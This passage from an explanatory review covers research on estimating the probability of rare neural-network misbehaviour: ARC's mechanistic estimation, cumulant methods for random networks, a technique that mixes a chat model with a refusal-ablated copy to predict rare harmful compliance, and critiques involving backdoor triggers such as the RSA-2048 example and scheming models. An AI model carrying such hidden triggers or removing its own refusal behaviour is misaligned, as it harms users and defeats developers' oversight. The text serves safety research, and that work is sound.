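*Average loss over the eight input distributions; lower is better. The last column converts the mean squared error of the logarithm, which Wu and Hilton also report, into a factor.*

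Searching for inputs beat reading activations at every model size. The random walk did better on the four-layer model, probably because combinations of tokens matter more there. Its estimates were still typically wrong by a factor of five, compared with a factor of 14 for a single well-chosen guess. Quadratic logit decomposition was barely better than that guess on four of the eight distributions in the four-layer model. Many more samples improved it, but it levelled off at a worse score than importance sampling, so its main weakness is the assumption that the two parts are independent.

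All these scores also somewhat overstate how well the methods would work in practice. Wu and Hilton corrected each method's raw estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities of the other targets in the same distribution. A developer worried about a catastrophe couldn't fit such a curve, because the true probabilities of similar catastrophes aren't known. The test behaviours were far simpler than the ones that matter, which would involve long answers or many actions in a row.

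Wu and Hilton still prefer to develop activation methods, because it can be easy to estimate how likely an output is even when searching for an input that produces it is hopeless. For example, SHA-256 is a standard function that scrambles any input into 256 bits, and no one knows how to find an input that gives a chosen output. Importance sampling would find nothing, but treating the output as random gives a sensible estimate of 2⁻²⁵⁶ for the probability that an input produces it. Activation-based estimates could also allow a new kind of training. Training a model to lower an importance-sampling estimate means training it on the bad inputs found, which is ordinary adversarial training, whereas lowering an activation-based estimate would need no bad inputs.

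### Predicting rare answers from a less cautious model

Researchers have had some success with a different shortcut in larger language models. In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri (2026) estimated how often Qwen 3 4B, a chat model with about 4 billion parameters, complies with harmful requests. They compared it with a copy whose internal direction responsible for refusals had been removed. At each token they mixed the two models' scores, with weight α on the original and 1 − α on the copy.

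As α rises towards 1, the logarithm of the compliance rate falls in a nearly straight line. If the mixed model complies 10% of the time at α = 0.5, 1% at 0.7 and 0.1% at 0.9, extending the line gives a rate of about 0.03% for the original model at α = 1. The tester needs only enough runs to measure the higher rates at smaller α.

Pernice and Aranguri tried this on requests that the original model had refused 100 times in a row, to identify which ones it would comply with at least once in 100,000 attempts. Their method did as well as random sampling with up to 30 times fewer runs, and it outperformed importance sampling.

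The prompt is fixed and only the model's choice of words is random, so the method measures how often a known request succeeds and doesn't help find an unknown trigger. It also requires a second model in which the behaviour is common. Developers have such a model for refusals, but they can't build one for a backdoor they don't suspect.

### The matching sampling principle

ARC has since moved from practical estimators to a general conjecture, the matching sampling principle. Averaging a network's output over N random inputs gives an expected squared error equal to the variance of the output divided by N. The conjecture is that reasoning from the network's structure can always do at least as well in the same time.

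In the first version that ARC gives, every network architecture has an estimator G, and every setting of the weights has an explanation π of its structure, at most a fixed multiple as long as the list of weights. Given the weights and π, the estimator must meet three requirements for every N:

- It takes no longer than a fixed multiple of the time for N runs of the network.
- Its squared error is at most the variance divided by N.
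- It is mechanistic.

"Mechanistic" has no formal definition yet, but ARC uses it to mean that the estimator deduces the average from how the network works instead of generalising from examples. Suppose G runs a network with n input bits on 100 inputs, the output is 1 every time, and π doesn't explain why. A sampler would estimate the average at 1. A mechanistic estimator that expects 0 on all other inputs would answer 100/2ⁿ, because it counts only the inputs it has checked.

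As stated, the conjecture has a loophole, because π could contain the right answer. ARC's full version gives the network a second input c, called the context, and requires G to be accurate on average over random contexts, since a short π can't list the answers for all of them.

ARC believes the conjecture because, in its view, a surprising average must have a cause. Suppose a simple calculation predicts that a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 half the time, but it actually does so 49% of the time. Perhaps different parts of the circuit share inputs, and π can record this. Or perhaps only the first ten bits affect the output, and the one-point gap arises by chance from their 1,024 possible combinations. Then π can record which bits matter, and G can run all 1,024 cases, which takes less work than the roughly 10,000 random samples needed to notice the difference.

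Matching random sampling is a weak guarantee for rare events, however. With a million runs, the error allowed for the tent function is about 3 × 10⁻⁸, while its true average is 10⁻⁹, so an estimator that always returns zero would pass. For rare misbehaviour, the conjecture itself therefore matters less than ARC's expectation that an estimator good enough to match sampling on every possible network would do far better on trained ones, which have a lot of structure to exploit.

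ARC also hoped to prove that a mechanistic estimator can always do slightly better than sampling. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) reports that this is false in general. An internal OpenAI model found a counterexample during a collaboration between ARC and OpenAI. The stronger result does hold in several special cases, such as estimating the share of assignments that satisfy a random logic formula. The counterexample does not refute the original principle, which is only that a mechanistic estimator can match sampling.

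### Random networks without running them

The clearest success so far is with untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for plain ReLU networks with random weights and normally distributed inputs. The method estimates a particular network's average output from its weights, without running the network on any input.

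If a single unit's input z is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, we can calculate the average of ReLU(z) without sampling. It is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Ten thousand random samples would estimate it with a typical error of 0.006. In a network, z is a weighted sum of the previous layer's values. Those values are no longer normal after passing through a ReLU, but a sum of many weakly related values is close to normal, and it gets closer as the layer gets wider.

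Wu and colleagues correct for the remaining difference by tracking cumulants. The first-order cumulants of a set of values are their means, and the second-order cumulants are their variances and covariances. Cumulants of third and higher order are zero for a normal distribution, so they measure how far the values depart from normality. The algorithm starts with the cumulants of the input, updates them at every layer, and returns the mean of the output. The update is exact for multiplication by weights and approximate for the ReLU, which the algorithm replaces with a series of polynomials.

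Tracking higher-order cumulants is more accurate but takes more computation. A layer of 256 units has 256⁴ (over 4 billion) fourth-order cumulants, counting every ordering. Wu and colleagues found a compressed form that needs only about 256³ (17 million) numbers. They proved that, for a fixed depth and sufficiently small target errors, this version needs less computation than sampling by a factor proportional to the width. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, and they expect it to extend to ReLU.

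At width 256, the method's squared error was about 1,000 times smaller than sampling's for the same amount of computation with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times smaller with four. With eight layers, the fourth-order version was worse than sampling. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error grows with the ratio of depth to width, raised to the power of the highest order tracked, so the method suits wide, shallow networks. These comparisons measure computation by the number of arithmetic operations. The method often takes longer to run than sampling because nobody has optimised the code.

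The method did best on rare events. Wu and colleagues changed the last step of four-layer networks so that the output was 1 when a value exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise. Using about as much computation as 5,695 random runs, the method had a relative error below 30% for probabilities near 2 in a million. A sample of 5,695 random runs would include such an event only about 1 time in 100. The method outperformed every alternative they tested for probabilities down to about 2 in 100 million.

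These rare outputs are in the far tail of a nearly bell-shaped distribution, which cumulants describe well. If someone planted a trigger in the same network, its outputs would form a separate bump. That bump could have almost no effect on the low-order cumulants, so an estimate based on them could miss it.

### What changes when the network is trained

*Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026), ARC's summary of this work, compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction. Every network starts with random weights, and the "inductive step" would update the estimate after each step of training. The current method fails on trained networks because training can make a few high-order cumulants large, and the algorithm drops them. ARC's idea is to follow the training and record which ones to keep.

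By 2025, ARC had made partial progress on this for networks with one very wide hidden layer, where only the output weights are trained. It knew how to pass the necessary information to the estimator but not how to do the remaining calculation efficiently in every case. Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one. This worked slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because the estimates became less reliable as the small network's weights stopped being random.

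*Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) describes the other problems that ARC has solved, which also have no learned parameters. Hilton, Christiano and Wu (2026) launched a contest with at least $100,000 in prizes in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, and it too began with random networks. These networks had eight hidden layers, a depth at which the published method had started to do worse than sampling.

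David Matolcsi, who used to work at ARC, argues in *Low Probability Estimation* that the general problem is "extremely hard, potentially impossible". His example is the probability that ChatGPT, given ten random English words as a prompt, writes at least 100 words and ends with "I want to kill you". A story could reach that ending in countless unlikely ways, and he sees no way to add up their probabilities. If the model can search the web, the probability also depends on what is on the web.

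He also doubts that multiplying probabilities works on real inputs. Suppose an AI misbehaves only when a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind, and each property appears in two of 10,000 sampled prompts. If the properties are assumed to be independent, the estimated chance of misbehaviour is about 8 in a trillion. But unkind prompts may well tend to be untrue too. That correlation depends on the people writing the prompts, and the model's weights may not contain it.

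ARC argues that the estimate has to use everything that the model, or the process that trained it, has used, but doesn't have to be accurate in absolute terms. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* illustrates this with 3-SAT formulas. Each condition holds for seven of the eight combinations of its three unknowns, so a formula with three conditions should hold about (7/8)³ = 67% of the time if the conditions are independent. The true figure for the formula that ARC prints is 62.5%, though the simple calculation is exactly right on average over randomly chosen formulas. It could be badly wrong if training chose the formula, but an estimator that followed the training could use the information it contains about how the formula was chosen.

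Matolcsi writes that after a year at ARC he still couldn't explain what it means for a training process to "know" such a probability. If the probability is the one a scheming model uses in its own plans, he thinks the task becomes extracting the model's hidden beliefs, an old, unsolved problem that these methods don't address.

Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, replies only indirectly, by noting that the critique came before much of the present agenda. When Matolcsi wrote, ARC's only experimental result was a method that performed worse than importance sampling. The random-network result is an advance on that, but it comes from untrained networks and does not help answer the question about the ten random words.

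In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director, gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers unnecessary. He thinks it very likely that everything a network does has a good explanation, but he puts the odds that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network at "less than 50-50".

### Explanations that people can read

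ARC does not expect people to understand its explanations, which could be as long and opaque as the network itself. Most interpretability research looks for descriptions people can read, such as "this direction in the activations represents wheels". Such a description can be evidence about untested inputs, because it predicts what the network will do on them.

Adversarial examples are a good way to check such predictions, as the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper has argued. If a network recognises cars by their wheels, adding a wheel to a picture of a ship should push its answer towards "car". When this works on pictures that weren't used to develop the explanation, it is good evidence that the mechanism is real. But if a faint pattern with no wheels in it also changes the answer to "car", the explanation has left something out. For the ordinary image networks described earlier, a gradient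 search finds such a pattern for nearly every photograph, so an explanation in terms of visible parts is incomplete for almost all of these networks, however well it fits the unaltered pictures.

Passing this test doesn't show that an explanation is complete either. The wheel mechanism may work exactly as described while a separate part of the network responds to a trigger.

That separate part is easy to miss, because researchers usually find features by studying activations on a large set of inputs. Sparse autoencoders, for example, learn to reconstruct these activations. If a feature is active on one input in a billion and the autoencoder's training data contain 100 million inputs, the feature has a 90% chance of never appearing. Even if it appears once, ignoring it hardly affects the autoencoder's average error, so training does little to make the autoencoder learn it.

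ARC has proposed a version that calculates its error over a whole distribution of activations, which in principle includes inputs too rare to sample. This solves the problem of missing data, but the error is still an average dominated by typical inputs. A feature for "lethal" might be decisive for estimating catastrophic behaviour yet almost useless for describing typical inputs, and ARC has not found an error measure that would give such features enough weight.

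Explaining every weight could avoid the dependence on data, since a dormant trigger has to be somewhere in the weights. This is feasible only for very small networks. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) presents trained networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters as test cases. The largest that ARC's researchers more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. They put substantial effort into one with 432 parameters but did not fully understand it.

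Two of the largest interpretability teams have moved away from trying to explain networks completely. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems with more direct uses. Lindsey described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026). Anthropic's team had long aimed to break networks into understandable components and describe how these interact, but it now concentrates on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

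One reason for the change is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output reveals less. The Anthropic team wants monitors that inspect a model's activations while it works, and better ways of investigating misbehaviour after it happens. Both need an input that the model has received, so the fact that a monitor has raised no alarms so far is no evidence about future inputs.

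### One trigger among 2¹²⁸ inputs

Suppose a model takes 128-bit inputs and misbehaves on exactly one of them. There are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible inputs, so the probability of misbehaviour on a random one is about 3 × 10⁻³⁹. To distinguish this model from one without the trigger, an estimator would need an error smaller than that. If the inputs really are random, the difference doesn't matter in practice, because the trigger will never come up. But as with the tent, the low average doesn't protect against an attacker who knows the trigger.

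Estimation is more useful for triggers between this extreme and the loose ones that random testing finds. A trigger might combine several conditions that are each fairly common but hardly ever occur together, as in ARC's three-condition example. A tester can also choose a narrower distribution in which the trigger is more likely, such as prompts that look like an unsupervised deployment. An estimate of one in a billion on that distribution would be a serious warning, even if nobody could produce the bad prompt.

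Estimating rare behaviour from a network's internals requires some idea of what the trigger looks like. Matolcsi recalls an example of Christiano's in which an AI behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that nobody has factored. The AI can check the factors by multiplying them, so it never responds to wrong ones. Testers can describe this trigger exactly but can't construct a distribution of inputs that gives it a noticeable probability. Training the model to lower the estimate wouldn't help either, because the trigger contributes almost nothing to the estimate.

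ARC's 2024 article gives a more extreme example. A function on N inputs is equally likely to be 0 everywhere or to be 1 at a single trigger input, and no efficient method can tell which. The sensible estimate of its average is 1/(2N), or 2⁻¹²⁹ for 128-bit inputs, whether or not the trigger exists.
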